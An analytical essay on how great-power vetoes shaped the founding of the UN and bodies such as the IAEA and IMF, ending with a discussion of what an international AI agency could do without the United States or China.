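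Roosevelt tried to persuade Gromyko one morning in his White House bedroom. *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* records Roosevelt saying that American husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never vote on it. He warned that the Soviet proposal would face difficulty in the Senate, though he thought the Senate could be persuaded to accept the quick use of force. Stalin replied on 14 September that the Council should work by unanimous agreement of the four leading powers.

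In 1939 the League Council expelled the Soviet Union, whose permanent seat gave it no say in the vote. James notes that Stalin recalled this when he insisted on a broad veto. Stalin also expected to have few friends on the new Council, whereas the Americans and British could count on many and so risked less by giving up their votes. A New York Times correspondent drew the opposite lesson from the League's history, writing in a September report preserved by Papers Past that the voting rule the Soviets wanted would bring back the old League, in which an aggressor's opposition could prevent action against it.

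Staff from the three delegations drafted a compromise, but Gromyko rejected it on 13 September. When the governments published their proposals in October, they left out the voting rule and noted in its place that the question was "still under consideration".

### Roosevelt's worry about Mexico and the Yalta formula

In December Roosevelt sent Stalin a formula much like the staff compromise, but Stalin rejected it. Under the formula, a permanent member involved in a dispute would abstain when the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could vote on sanctions or force.

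Roosevelt also had doubts. James cites a State Department memorandum of 8 January 1945 in which Roosevelt said he was "still worrying" about a quarrel between, say, the United States and Mexico that the Council might decide without an American vote. Three days later he met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *Extracts From the Diary of Edward R. Stettinius, Jr., Secretary of State* (Stettinius, 1945) records that Roosevelt expected to have to yield to the Soviet Union on unanimity, and that in return he expected it to drop its demand for seventeen votes in the Assembly, one for itself and one for each of its sixteen republics.

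Pasvolsky was still defending the compromise to Gromyko that same day. *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* records his list of what the great powers could still veto under Roosevelt's formula: the admission or expulsion of members, any finding that a threat to peace existed, any measure to deal with it, and the agreements under which members would supply troops. They would abstain only when the Council investigated a dispute to which they were party, called on them to settle it or recommended terms. He said that large groups of Americans were uneasy about a veto without even this exception. Gromyko answered that a split over the first decision, whether a dispute endangered peace, would damage the unity on which everything else depended.

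Stalin gave way at Yalta in February. After Stettinius had explained the formula again, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced on 7 February that it fully guaranteed the unity of the great powers. According to *Bohlen Minutes* (Bohlen, 1945), Molotov then immediately asked for Assembly seats for two or three Soviet republics instead of sixteen.

Under the formula, a decision on anything but procedure needed seven of the Council's eleven votes, including those of all the permanent members entitled to vote. In Roosevelt's example, the Council could have investigated the quarrel with Mexico and recommended terms without an American vote, although Britain or the Soviet Union could have vetoed the recommendation. The United States could have vetoed an embargo or any other coercive measure to enforce those terms.

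### The smaller states at San Francisco

The smaller states could first contest the formula when the conference to complete the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. Many argued that any veto violated the sovereign equality that the Moscow Declaration had promised them. The Australian foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto on the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting, but said, "What we object to is a veto on a talking match." One of his proposals would have required three vetoes to defeat a motion.

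In May the smaller states sent the sponsoring governments 23 questions about what the Yalta formula meant. Several American delegates also had doubts about it, as the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) show. At that meeting, on 26 May, Vandenberg said he would accept the formula only because he was forced to. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, was willing to agree to something he did not believe in, but not to say he believed in it. Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant secretary of state, thought it impossible to justify a veto over peaceful settlement.

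These objections concerned investigation and settlement, which the veto also covered when a permanent member was not a party. The four governments defended this by arguing that an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in force. Vandenberg remarked that such a chain could start without having to end that way. He and his colleagues supported the formula anyway, largely because Roosevelt had proposed it and Moscow would have treated any retreat as a breach of faith. Pasvolsky, who was "thoroughly satisfied" with it, argued that the only practical alternative was to require every member to agree, as in the League.

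On 1 June the Soviet government went further and claimed a veto over whether the Council could even discuss a dispute. Harry Hopkins was already in Moscow as an envoy for Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died on 12 April. Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what it was about, called it insignificant and accepted the American position. Stettinius later wrote that the conference would have failed to create the United Nations if Stalin had supported Molotov.

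France had by then abandoned the smaller states. It had at first indicated it would not take a permanent seat, but its leaders came to see the veto as a way to keep the Council out of French affairs, including colonial ones.

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China then refused any further change. They also held that a permanent member could veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. Connally, now a delegate, told the other countries' representatives that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the charter!" By his own account, he then tore up his copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table.

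The committee approved the voting rule in June by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions. More than a third of the delegations present declined to support the rule, even though they believed that rejecting it would leave them with no organisation.

### Who wanted the veto

James describes the veto as having "multiple parentage". He rejects both the claim, often made in popular accounts, that Stalin forced it on Roosevelt and the view that it was mainly an American invention that secured the Senate's consent. He quotes the New York Times journalist James Reston, who wrote in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

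The United States wanted a veto over the use of force. The State Department's drafts had included one since 1943, and a general told the delegation on 26 May that the American military had recommended the formula before Dumbarton Oaks. But the Soviet government wanted a broader veto that also covered peaceful settlement and its own disputes. For a few days, it wanted the veto to cover discussion as well. American leaders mainly wanted to prevent anyone from committing their forces or imposing sanctions over their opposition. Several American delegates, including Vandenberg, would have preferred a narrower veto than the one they defended.

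Connally made the clearest link to the League. He told the delegation that the biggest difficulty in the fight over the League had been that a nation could be committed without its approval, and that the Yalta formula gave the United States some discretion. His remark is better evidence of senators' thinking than a later memoir because he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and was speaking in a closed meeting. He was objecting to the Covenant's automatic obligations, not complaining that the League had lacked a veto. According to a draft statement the delegation discussed that afternoon, the League Council's permanent members had always had one.

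### The Senate's consent

Truman approved the finished Charter at San Francisco and sent it to the Senate on 2 July. The Senate consented on 28 July by 89 votes to 2, with five senators not voting. Opponents would have needed another 29 senators to defeat it.

Truman wrote in his 1955 memoirs that all the government's civil and military experts favoured the veto, and that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". According to James, Vandenberg was "thrilled" that the veto was "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint". James doesn't date this remark, but it sounds like Vandenberg's reaction to Hull's plan in 1944, before the Yalta formula extended the veto to matters he thought it should not cover. His praise and his objection are consistent if he wanted a veto over American participation in wars but disliked one over investigations.

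The Senate never voted on a Charter without a veto, so Truman's claim remains a prediction, and presidents sometimes misjudged the Senate. Roosevelt had told Gromyko that senators would resist letting a great power vote on a dispute in which it was involved. Less than a year later, they approved a Charter that allowed this for decisions on sanctions and force, with only two votes against. Roosevelt may have exaggerated the danger to strengthen his position with Stalin. Truman had no such motive in 1955, but he was defending a decision that many people had come to regret.

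The veto also mattered because of the Council's new powers. If seven members could have ordered an embargo or called up troops over American opposition, senators would have given up more control than in 1919, when the League Council could only recommend military action. It is hard to see two-thirds of them accepting that. Truman was probably right that the Senate would have rejected a Council with binding powers and no veto, but his claim that "no arrangement" would have passed goes too far. Many senators might have accepted a Council that could only make recommendations, or one that let dissenting states opt out.

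### The Charter and Lodge's reservations

The most direct way to judge what the veto contributed is to compare the Charter with the reservations that the Senate adopted in 1920. Leo Gross, an international lawyer, made this comparison in *The Charter of the United Nations and the Lodge Reservations* (1947). He concluded that the Roosevelt administration had kept out of the Charter all the important matters to which the Senate majority had objected. He left open whether it did so to win over the Senate or because it had come to regard the League as an unworkable model.

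| Objection in 1920 | What the Charter provided | Did the American veto meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic duty to defend other members | No such duty; enforcement follows a Council decision | Yes, once the drafters had removed the duty |
| Automatic embargo | The Council decides on sanctions | Yes |
| Troops sent without Congress's consent | Agreements on troops, which each state ratifies | No |
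| Outside judgement of domestic questions | A ban on intervention, except for enforcement | Only against enforcement |
| Interference with the Monroe Doctrine | Collective self-defence and regional bodies | No; other states' vetoes were a threat |
| Outside judgement of a member's right to leave | No clause on withdrawal | No |
| The British Empire's six Assembly votes | Separate votes remained, but Assembly resolutions do not bind | Partly |

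UN members promise not to attack one another's territory but do not promise to defend it. If Hungary had invaded Romania under the Charter, the United States would have had no duty to impose an embargo or send help until the Security Council required it, and the United States could have vetoed that decision. The League's veto had not given this protection, and the Charter's did only because the drafters had also dropped the automatic duties in Articles 10 and 16 of the League Covenant.

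As in the League, a veto cast by the president's delegate did little to protect Congress. The drafters dealt with this in Article 43. Members supply forces to the Council only under special agreements, which they ratify by their own constitutional processes. During the Senate debate, Truman promised to submit any such agreement to both houses. The United Nations Participation Act of December 1945 required their approval, but the president could then supply the agreed forces without asking again. The act also let the president impose any embargo the Council ordered. Roosevelt had lacked that power in 1935, when American companies were selling oil to Italy.

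The great powers never agreed on what forces to provide, so the United States never signed an agreement under Article 43. In 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Truman sent American troops without asking Congress to authorise the war. Lodge had feared that a president would commit the country alone, and neither the veto nor Article 43 prevented Truman from doing so.

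Article 2 bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Council takes enforcement measures, which the United States can veto. The article does not specify who decides what counts as domestic. When the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, Connally had the Senate add a condition that excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Lodge had demanded much the same of the League in his fourth reservation.

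The Monroe Doctrine was the hardest case, partly because of the veto. In March 1945 the American republics had declared at a conference in Mexico that they would treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Under the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, regional groups needed the Council's permission for enforcement, so a Soviet or British veto could have stopped the republics from acting together. Vandenberg and John Foster Dulles, a Republican adviser to the delegation, pressed for a change. According to the U.S. State Department, when the delegation discussed Dulles's wording on 12 May, some feared that it would lead to similar arrangements elsewhere and weaken the new organisation.

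The result was Article 51, which lets states defend themselves and one another against an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* says the new language also preserved existing statements such as the Monroe Doctrine. But unlike the Covenant, the Charter doesn't mention the doctrine. At the Senate's hearings, Eugene Millikin of Colorado pointed out that the doctrine went much further than defence against an actual attack.

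The British Empire's six votes caused little trouble in 1945, although Britain and its five associated members each had a seat in the General Assembly and the Soviet Union obtained three. At Yalta, Roosevelt had secured the option of asking for two extra American votes, but he never used it. Because the Security Council held the main enforcement powers, extra votes in the Assembly mattered less than they had in 1920.

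On 23 July a senator summed up the case for the Charter in a speech that Gross quotes. The senator said that nobody could call on the United States to join in sanctions without its consent, that domestic questions lay outside the organisation's jurisdiction, that the Monroe Doctrine was unimpaired and that the right to withdraw was absolute. "In a word," the senator concluded, "the flag stays on the dome of the Capitol." Only the assurance on sanctions rested mainly on the veto. Lodge's grandson, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., also a Massachusetts Republican, said his grandfather would have approved the treaty.

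### The war, the delegates and the campaign

The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1920 and approved the UN Charter in 1945. Both treaties offered the United States a veto, and much else changed between the two votes, so the veto alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

The war had discredited the idea that the United States could stay safe by keeping out of world affairs. The Senate had endorsed an international organisation in November 1943, before the State Department had decided on a voting rule. The Charter reached senators while American troops were still fighting Japan, before interest in foreign affairs could fade. Yet broad support for joining the League had not been enough in 1920, when the Senate and Wilson quarrelled over the terms.

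Roosevelt avoided repeating that quarrel partly by choosing delegates whom senators trusted. Origins says half the delegation was Republican, but James lists only three Republicans among the seven official delegates: Vandenberg, Stassen and Representative Charles Eaton of New Jersey. Vandenberg had no reason to lead a fight over reservations in July, since he had helped obtain the language on self-defence in May. Truman, unlike Wilson, was also willing to accept the Senate's interpretation of what the country was promising.

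The State Department ran its first large publicity campaign to promote the plan. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, it sent the text of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people, while the Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly bankrupted itself by mailing another 318,000 copies. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent in March 1945. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 to 80 per cent between Roosevelt's January address to Congress and the weeks after Yalta. Yalta was also front-page news, so that rise cannot all be due to the campaign, and the Senate's vote of 1943 came before the campaign began. The campaign probably did more to discourage opposition than to create support.

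The Charter was separate from the peace treaty, which removed another source of opposition. In July 1945 senators could approve the United Nations without endorsing any settlement. Some might have voted against the Charter if approving it had also meant endorsing the settlement Stalin was imposing on Poland.

The war and the administration's preparation created a large majority for joining some organisation. The Charter's terms kept that majority from splitting as the League's supporters had in 1920. The veto was the most important of those terms wherever the Security Council could issue orders. On troops, domestic questions, withdrawal and the Monroe Doctrine, senators relied on other provisions or on their own interpretation of the text.

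### The price

Time's *Week of Oct. 4, 1944* had already reported that the Soviet demand would let a great power veto action against an aggressor "even if the vetoing power was itself the aggressor". The Yalta formula conceded this veto over sanctions and the use of force. The League had imposed sanctions on Italy and expelled the Soviet Union while each held a permanent seat. Under the Charter, either could have vetoed such a measure.

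The veto limited the Council's military options less than it appears to, because an attack on the Soviet Union or the United States in the Council's name would have meant another world war under any voting rule. Evatt accepted a veto on force partly for this reason. The loss was greater for embargoes and formal condemnation, which other states could have attempted at far less risk. Russia used its veto in 2022 to block a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and permanent members can protect their allies in the same way.

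Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the United States and the Soviet Union were both casting vetoes on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years, but the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970. Before then, it could usually find enough friendly votes to defeat a proposal without a veto, which is why American officials had felt able to consider an abstention rule. The Soviet Union had no such majority and vetoed often from 1946.

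In 1950, at American urging, the Assembly declared that it could recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto blocked the Council, but it cannot require any member to take part. The other members cannot remove the veto either, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

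## Whether great powers need a veto in order to join

All five permanent members received a veto in 1945, so the founding of the United Nations cannot show whether any of them would have joined without one. Other organisations provide better evidence, because great powers have joined some that offered them no veto. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps to compare the cases.

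### A model of the decision to join

A state joins an organisation if it values membership more than staying out, which is worth U. Membership brings a benefit, B, but other members may adopt a decision that harms the state. If the chance of such a decision is q and the harm is H, membership without a veto is worth B − qH.

If every great power has a veto, the state can block any harmful decision, and the expected loss qH disappears. But the other great powers can also block decisions that the state wants. If v is the share of the benefit lost to their vetoes, membership is worth (1 − v)B.

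Drawing on a 2014 paper by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, Forethought calls losses like qH "exploitation costs" and losses like vB "decision costs". Stricter voting rules lower exploitation costs but raise decision costs.

Suppose that B = 10, q = 0.2, H = 40, v = 0.5 and U = 3:

| Terms of membership | Calculation | Value | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes | 10 − (0.2 × 40) | 2 | No |
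| Vetoes for all great powers | (1 − 0.5) × 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Vetoes, plus an automatic obligation costing 8 | 5 − 8 | −3 | No |
| No vetoes, but weaker powers, so that H = 10 | 10 − (0.2 × 10) | 8 | Yes |

Without vetoes, a harmful decision is unlikely but would be so damaging that the state stays out. Vetoes halve the benefit of joining but remove that risk, so the state joins.

Adding an automatic obligation, like those in Articles 10 and 16 of the Covenant, reverses the result even with the veto. This is one reading of what happened in 1919. Removing the obligation, as the drafters of the Charter did, returns the value to 5.

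If the organisation can do little harm, the state joins without a veto, and even prefers that no member has one. With these numbers, a veto changes the state's decision only if the expected harm is more than 7 and other states' vetoes destroy less than 70 per cent of the benefit. Otherwise, the state either joins without a veto or stays out even with one.

The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, although in 1919 a third of the senators voting could keep the United States out. It also treats U, the value of staying out, as fixed, although that value depends on what other states do. An outsider may lose influence over rules that everyone else adopts, but it may also profit from staying out, as American oil companies did when League members imposed sanctions on Italy.

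### Voting in the IAEA

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although neither received a veto. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. Many proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model.

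All members of the IAEA sit in its General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors takes most decisions. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives each governor one vote and requires a two-thirds majority to set the budget and a simple majority for most other questions. The Board had 23 members in 1957, so with everyone present, twelve votes could pass an ordinary decision even if the United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it.

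The great powers did have assured seats. According to Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), the outgoing Board designated thirteen members and the General Conference elected ten. Five of the thirteen seats went to the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which in 1957 were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The other eight went to leading states in regions the five did not cover, producers of uranium or thorium, and a supplier of technical help.

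The negotiators had considered stronger privileges, including votes weighted by contributions, according to *Atoms for Peace* by Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators. They dropped weighted voting largely because they could not easily compare the value of different materials. They also rejected formal permanent seats because nobody could devise lasting criteria for them. The five leading states still received what amounted to permanent membership for as long as they kept their lead, whether or not they contributed anything.

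The Soviet Union had fought hardest for a broad veto in 1945, but it asked for less in October 1955. It wanted the Security Council's permanent members to sit permanently on the Board as well, and financial decisions to need a three-quarters majority. Bechhoefer and Stein's summary of the Soviet proposals includes no demand for a veto. The final Statute gave Moscow neither the three-quarters rule nor a formally permanent seat.

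Moscow had good reason to expect defeats. Its only allies on the first Board were Czechoslovakia and Romania, so the Soviet bloc had three of the 23 votes. According to Mayhew, the Soviet delegate complained in 1961 of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies. The Soviet Union wanted the seats divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but it never formally proposed this, and it stayed in the agency without getting the change.

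### What the IAEA could not demand

In the model's terms, q was high for the Soviet Union but H was low. A state that ratified the Statute had to pay its share of the administrative budget and was expected to provide whatever information it judged helpful. Inspections and the other safeguards applied only when a state received the agency's help with a project or asked for them. Bechhoefer and Stein did not expect the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada to apply for help in the foreseeable future.

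The agency also could not make the great powers hand over nuclear material. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50 kilograms of fissionable material, but both offers were voluntary. In his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute* (1957), Eisenhower assured senators that the country was "under no obligation to disclose secret information". An early draft would have given the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes about the Statute, but the negotiators dropped this because the Soviet Union opposed it.

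India objected to the resulting inequality, warning in observations printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1957) that smaller states would be subject to safeguards "while the Great Powers are above them". The inequality was real, and it helps to explain why the great powers could accept majority voting, since most of the obligations that a majority could enforce fell on other states.

If a state broke its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board could cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and report the state to the United Nations. Only the Security Council could order an embargo or an attack. The IAEA therefore shows that great powers will join an inspection agency in which they have no veto, but they joined knowing that they could still veto enforcement in the Security Council.

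The Soviet Union may also have joined because the agency was going ahead anyway. In April 1955 the United States told Moscow that it would continue negotiating with other states regardless of Soviet participation, and in July the Soviet government agreed to take part. The order of events doesn't prove that the American message caused the Soviet decision, but Moscow probably preferred having no agency to staying out of one run by the West.

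This threat was credible because the Statute needed only eighteen ratifications to come into force, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The agency could therefore have started without either superpower. The UN Charter, by contrast, could not come into force until all five permanent members had ratified it.

### The Senate and the right to leave

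American senators had some of the same worries about the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 as about the League in 1919. At a White House meeting on 2 May, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said they feared that Communist China might join and that other members might later amend the Agency's Statute against American interests. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records the administration's answers, which relied mainly on the right to leave and did not mention a veto.

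Two of these answers were wrong. The memorandum claims that the United States could leave "at any time on due notice", but the Statute allowed ordinary withdrawal only after five years. A member could leave earlier if it was unwilling to accept an amendment, but admitting China would not have required one. The memorandum is also wrong that an amendment could bind the United States only if it ratified the change. An amendment bound every member once two-thirds of the General Conference had approved it and two-thirds of all members had accepted it, and a state that disagreed could escape it only by leaving.

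The Senate dealt with this risk when it consented to the Statute. It required the president to submit every amendment for its consent, and declared that the United States "will not remain a member" if an amendment took effect that the Senate had formally refused. Congress put the same principle into a law of 28 August 1957, which survives in the U.S. Code's *Termination of authority and participation in Agency* (2007). In his first reservation, Lodge had tried to protect the right to leave the League. A similar protection was enough for the United States to join a much weaker organisation without a veto in 1957.

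### The Baruch Plan

The same two powers had failed to agree on a much stronger nuclear agency eleven years earlier. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to weapons, including uranium mines, and its inspectors would look for secret work. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system took effect.

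Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain for states that broke the rules. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union could still have used its Security Council veto on other matters, but not to block punishment for a nuclear violation.

Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet representative at the United Nations, refused to give up the veto. He proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then negotiate controls. Moscow faced a large risk of a harmful decision because it had few allies in the Commission or the Council, and punishment could have meant sanctions or war.

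On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and sent it to the Security Council. The plan then stalled because it could not work without Soviet agreement. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that a Soviet veto defeated the plan on the day of the Commission's vote, but the Soviet Union did not cast a veto until 22 June 1948, when nine of the Council's eleven members voted to endorse the Commission's work.

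The Soviet Union's refusal is the best evidence that a great power may stay out of a body that can punish it without its consent. But it doesn't show that a veto over punishment would have brought the Soviet Union in. Membership would still have automatically required it to accept foreign ownership of its mines and inspections on its territory, and the United States would have kept its bombs during the transition while the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. Mayhew writes that the Commission spent six years in almost fruitless debate over how much access inspectors should have and what they could measure. Even with a veto, the Soviet Union might have been like the state at −3 in the model.

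The Soviet Union rejected an agency that would have owned Soviet plants, but later accepted majority voting in the IAEA, which could not inspect them without an invitation. The contrast is striking, but the difference between the agencies cannot fully explain the change, because by the time the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, it had nuclear weapons and Stalin was dead.

### Weighted votes in the Monetary Fund

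The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives its largest member a veto in practice without naming any state in its voting rules. Members receive votes mainly according to their quotas, which reflect the size of their economies and determine how much they pay in. Each also receives a fixed number of basic votes, which together make up about 5 per cent of the total.

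Changes to the International Monetary Fund's quotas and founding treaty need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so these changes cannot pass without it, and Forethought notes that no other country can block them alone. In December 2010, for example, the Fund's governors approved a reform that moved voting power towards China and other emerging economies, but it could not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

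Most other decisions, including most loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. The United States cannot formally stop a loan alone, although the Fund's executive directors usually seek consensus and rarely vote. Its voting share therefore protects it more against unwelcome changes to the Fund's structure than against unwelcome loans.

The threshold has risen as American voting power has declined. In the 1940s the United States had about a third of the votes, and the most important changes required 80 per cent. Members raised the requirement to 85 per cent in amendments that took effect in 1969 and 1978, which preserved the American veto as the country's share fell below a fifth. Weighted votes protect a state permanently only if it can also influence the threshold.

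Other great powers joined the International Monetary Fund on less favourable terms than the United States. Britain and France were founding members, Beijing took over China's seat in 1980 and Russia joined in 1992. None of them can now single-handedly block a decision that requires an 85 per cent majority. They wanted access to the Fund and could accept the risk of losing votes about money.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the International Monetary Fund in 1944 but did not join. Its planned quota was about 14 per cent of the total, too little to block decisions under the original 80 per cent majority rule. But its refusal is weak evidence that it needed a veto, because Soviet officials also disliked having to report gold holdings and other economic data. That obligation was automatic, so a larger share of the votes would not have removed it.

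Weighted voting can also come closer to a full veto. Intelsat, which Western states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, weighted votes by international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent of the votes during the early years. Unless members agreed unanimously, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. For decisions on matters such as the budget and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, which the United States could get without European support.

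The United States could have built the satellite system alone, so it had an unusually good alternative to membership. It accepted some limits on its control because an international organisation would look better. Weighted voting let it do this without giving every other large state a veto, so it lost less of the benefit through obstruction than it would have under the Security Council's rules.

### The Soviet boycott and China's seat

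A veto protects a state only if the state's government can cast it. The Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing in October 1949, but the Republic of China still held the Chinese seat on the Security Council after it moved to Taiwan. The Soviet Union began to boycott the Council over this in January 1950.

North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South on 25 June. The UN Security Council called on it to withdraw, and two days later recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The second resolution passed by seven votes to one, with Yugoslavia against and Egypt and India not voting. Seven votes were the minimum needed to pass it, and one of them came from the Republic of China. If Beijing had held that seat, the resolution would probably have failed even without a Soviet veto.

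The Soviet government argued that the Council could not act without the concurring votes of all five permanent members. The other members did not treat an absence as a veto. On 7 July the Council asked the states sending troops to put those troops under an American commander. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and in September vetoed a resolution condemning North Korea.

The Soviet Union had lost on a question of war, but it did not leave the United Nations. The resolution of June 1950 only recommended help for South Korea, so the Soviet Union did not have to contribute, and by returning it could stop the Council from doing more. The boycott also shows that a body can sometimes act more easily without a great power. It is less clear how much the Council's action added, since Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to support South Korea before the Council recommended military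 help.

The People's Republic of China was still outside the United Nations when its troops entered the Korean War in October 1950. The following February the General Assembly found that it had engaged in aggression, and in May the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods. As a non-member, China could not vote against either resolution, but it kept fighting. The military commanders agreed to an armistice in 1953.

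On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to give China's seat to Beijing. The dispute was over who represented China, and the Charter already attached a veto to the seat, so the vote is little evidence of whether Beijing would have refused a seat without one. Beijing's long exclusion shows that the United Nations could survive without a great power, though the organization had little control over that power's conduct.

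Beijing's choices in the 1980s are more informative. It took China's seat in the Monetary Fund and, in 1984, joined the IAEA, though it could block little on its own in either organisation. Mayhew describes how IAEA members amended the Statute that year to make room for China among the designated members of the Board. The US Senate approved the amendment by 97 votes to none in 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732* (1988), and it came into force in 1990. A strong claim to a regular seat was enough for China to join.

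### Protections that can replace a veto

Limiting a body's powers is the most reliable substitute for a veto, because it reduces the harm that a lost vote can do. The IAEA, for example, could not order the United States or the Soviet Union to open their weapons plants. Forethought gives a similar explanation for Western membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 treaty that gave every state one vote. It was mainly a place to negotiate, and members could leave easily. But limited powers can also reduce the benefit of joining, since a weak inspection agency may fail to stop the weapons programme that its members fear.

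Weighted votes reduce the chance of a harmful decision and let the organisation keep its powers, but they can protect only a few states. Under an 85 per cent rule, a member needs over 15 per cent of the votes to block a decision alone, so at most six members can have that power. Under a two-thirds rule, a member needs over a third, so at most two can. Other members must also accept less influence, which they did more readily in the Monetary Fund, where votes follow contributions, than they might in a body that could order the use of force.

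An assured seat gives a state information and a chance to bargain before a vote, but it offers weaker protection than a veto. The Soviet Union had an assured seat on the IAEA's Board and still expected to be outvoted. A 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining guaranteed the United States, as the world's largest economy, a seat on the Council of the International Seabed Authority, yet the US Senate has never voted on joining. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted votes, though some senators have also objected to the underlying treaty on the law of the sea.

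Opt-outs let a state refuse to take part in a decision without stopping everyone else. One version of the plan that Hull's planners considered in 1943 would have excused a dissenting great power from enforcement. Nuclear inspections already allow similar exemptions. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States has volunteered for some inspections but can exclude activities that affect its national security. When the Senate approved an additional inspection protocol, it attached two conditions and eight understandings, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Such exemptions make it easier to join, but they leave the most dangerous activities largely beyond inspectors' reach.

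The right to leave limits how long a state must live with a harmful decision. It also gives a large contributor influence while it remains a member. In September 1982, the IAEA's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation until the following year. But leaving cannot undo an inspection that has already revealed a secret. Bechhoefer and Stein also warned that states that depended on the agency for nuclear fuel would find it hard to leave, since their obligations under existing projects would continue.

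Limited powers, assured seats and a right to leave protect great powers best where the organisation does not need to compel them. The IAEA offered all three, and both Washington and Moscow accepted majority voting. A body that could order them to shut down weapons plants, and punish them for refusing, would have to give up some of that authority to offer the same protection. A great power may accept such a body only if it has a veto or enough weighted votes to block decisions, and neither will help if it objects to the inspections themselves.

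## What an AI agency could do without the United States or China

Claim 4 in the argument for great-power vetoes is that a body its strongest members can block is better than one they do not join. For an AI agency, this depends on how much the agency could do without them, and the answer varies with the task. Proposals give such an agency up to five functions:

| Function | What the agency would need | Whose participation it needs |
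|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Experts and evidence about AI systems | Neither government's, though their access to developers would help |
| Setting standards | Expertise, and a market that requires compliance | At least one large market |
| Inspecting developers | Legal access to offices and data centres | Every state that hosts them, above all the United States |
| Limiting training | Control over nearly all large-scale compute | Both, and eventually other hosts of compute |
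| Sharing benefits | Models, chips, money and teachers | Any donor that has them |

### Science and standards

Scientists can assess AI without their governments' approval. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, was their first assessment. Two members are from the United States and two from China, but all 40 serve in a personal capacity. The panel had full discretion over the content, so neither Washington nor Beijing could veto a finding. About a hundred experts had completed a separate international safety report in February 2026. China was among the 30 countries and organisations that backed it, but the United States declined to.

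A scientific panel's main weakness is that it depends on developers for evidence. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, according to the UN panel, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. An agency without the United States could not compel American companies to disclose more. The US government has better access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may also give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. American membership would help a scientific body most if Washington shared what it learned from this access.

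Researchers can study open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, because the developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training. Anyone with enough hardware can download and test these models. An assessment based on them would miss the most capable systems but would be only some months out of date.

Membership does not guarantee a complete assessment either. The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, yet the General Assembly's resolution bars the panel from considering military AI.

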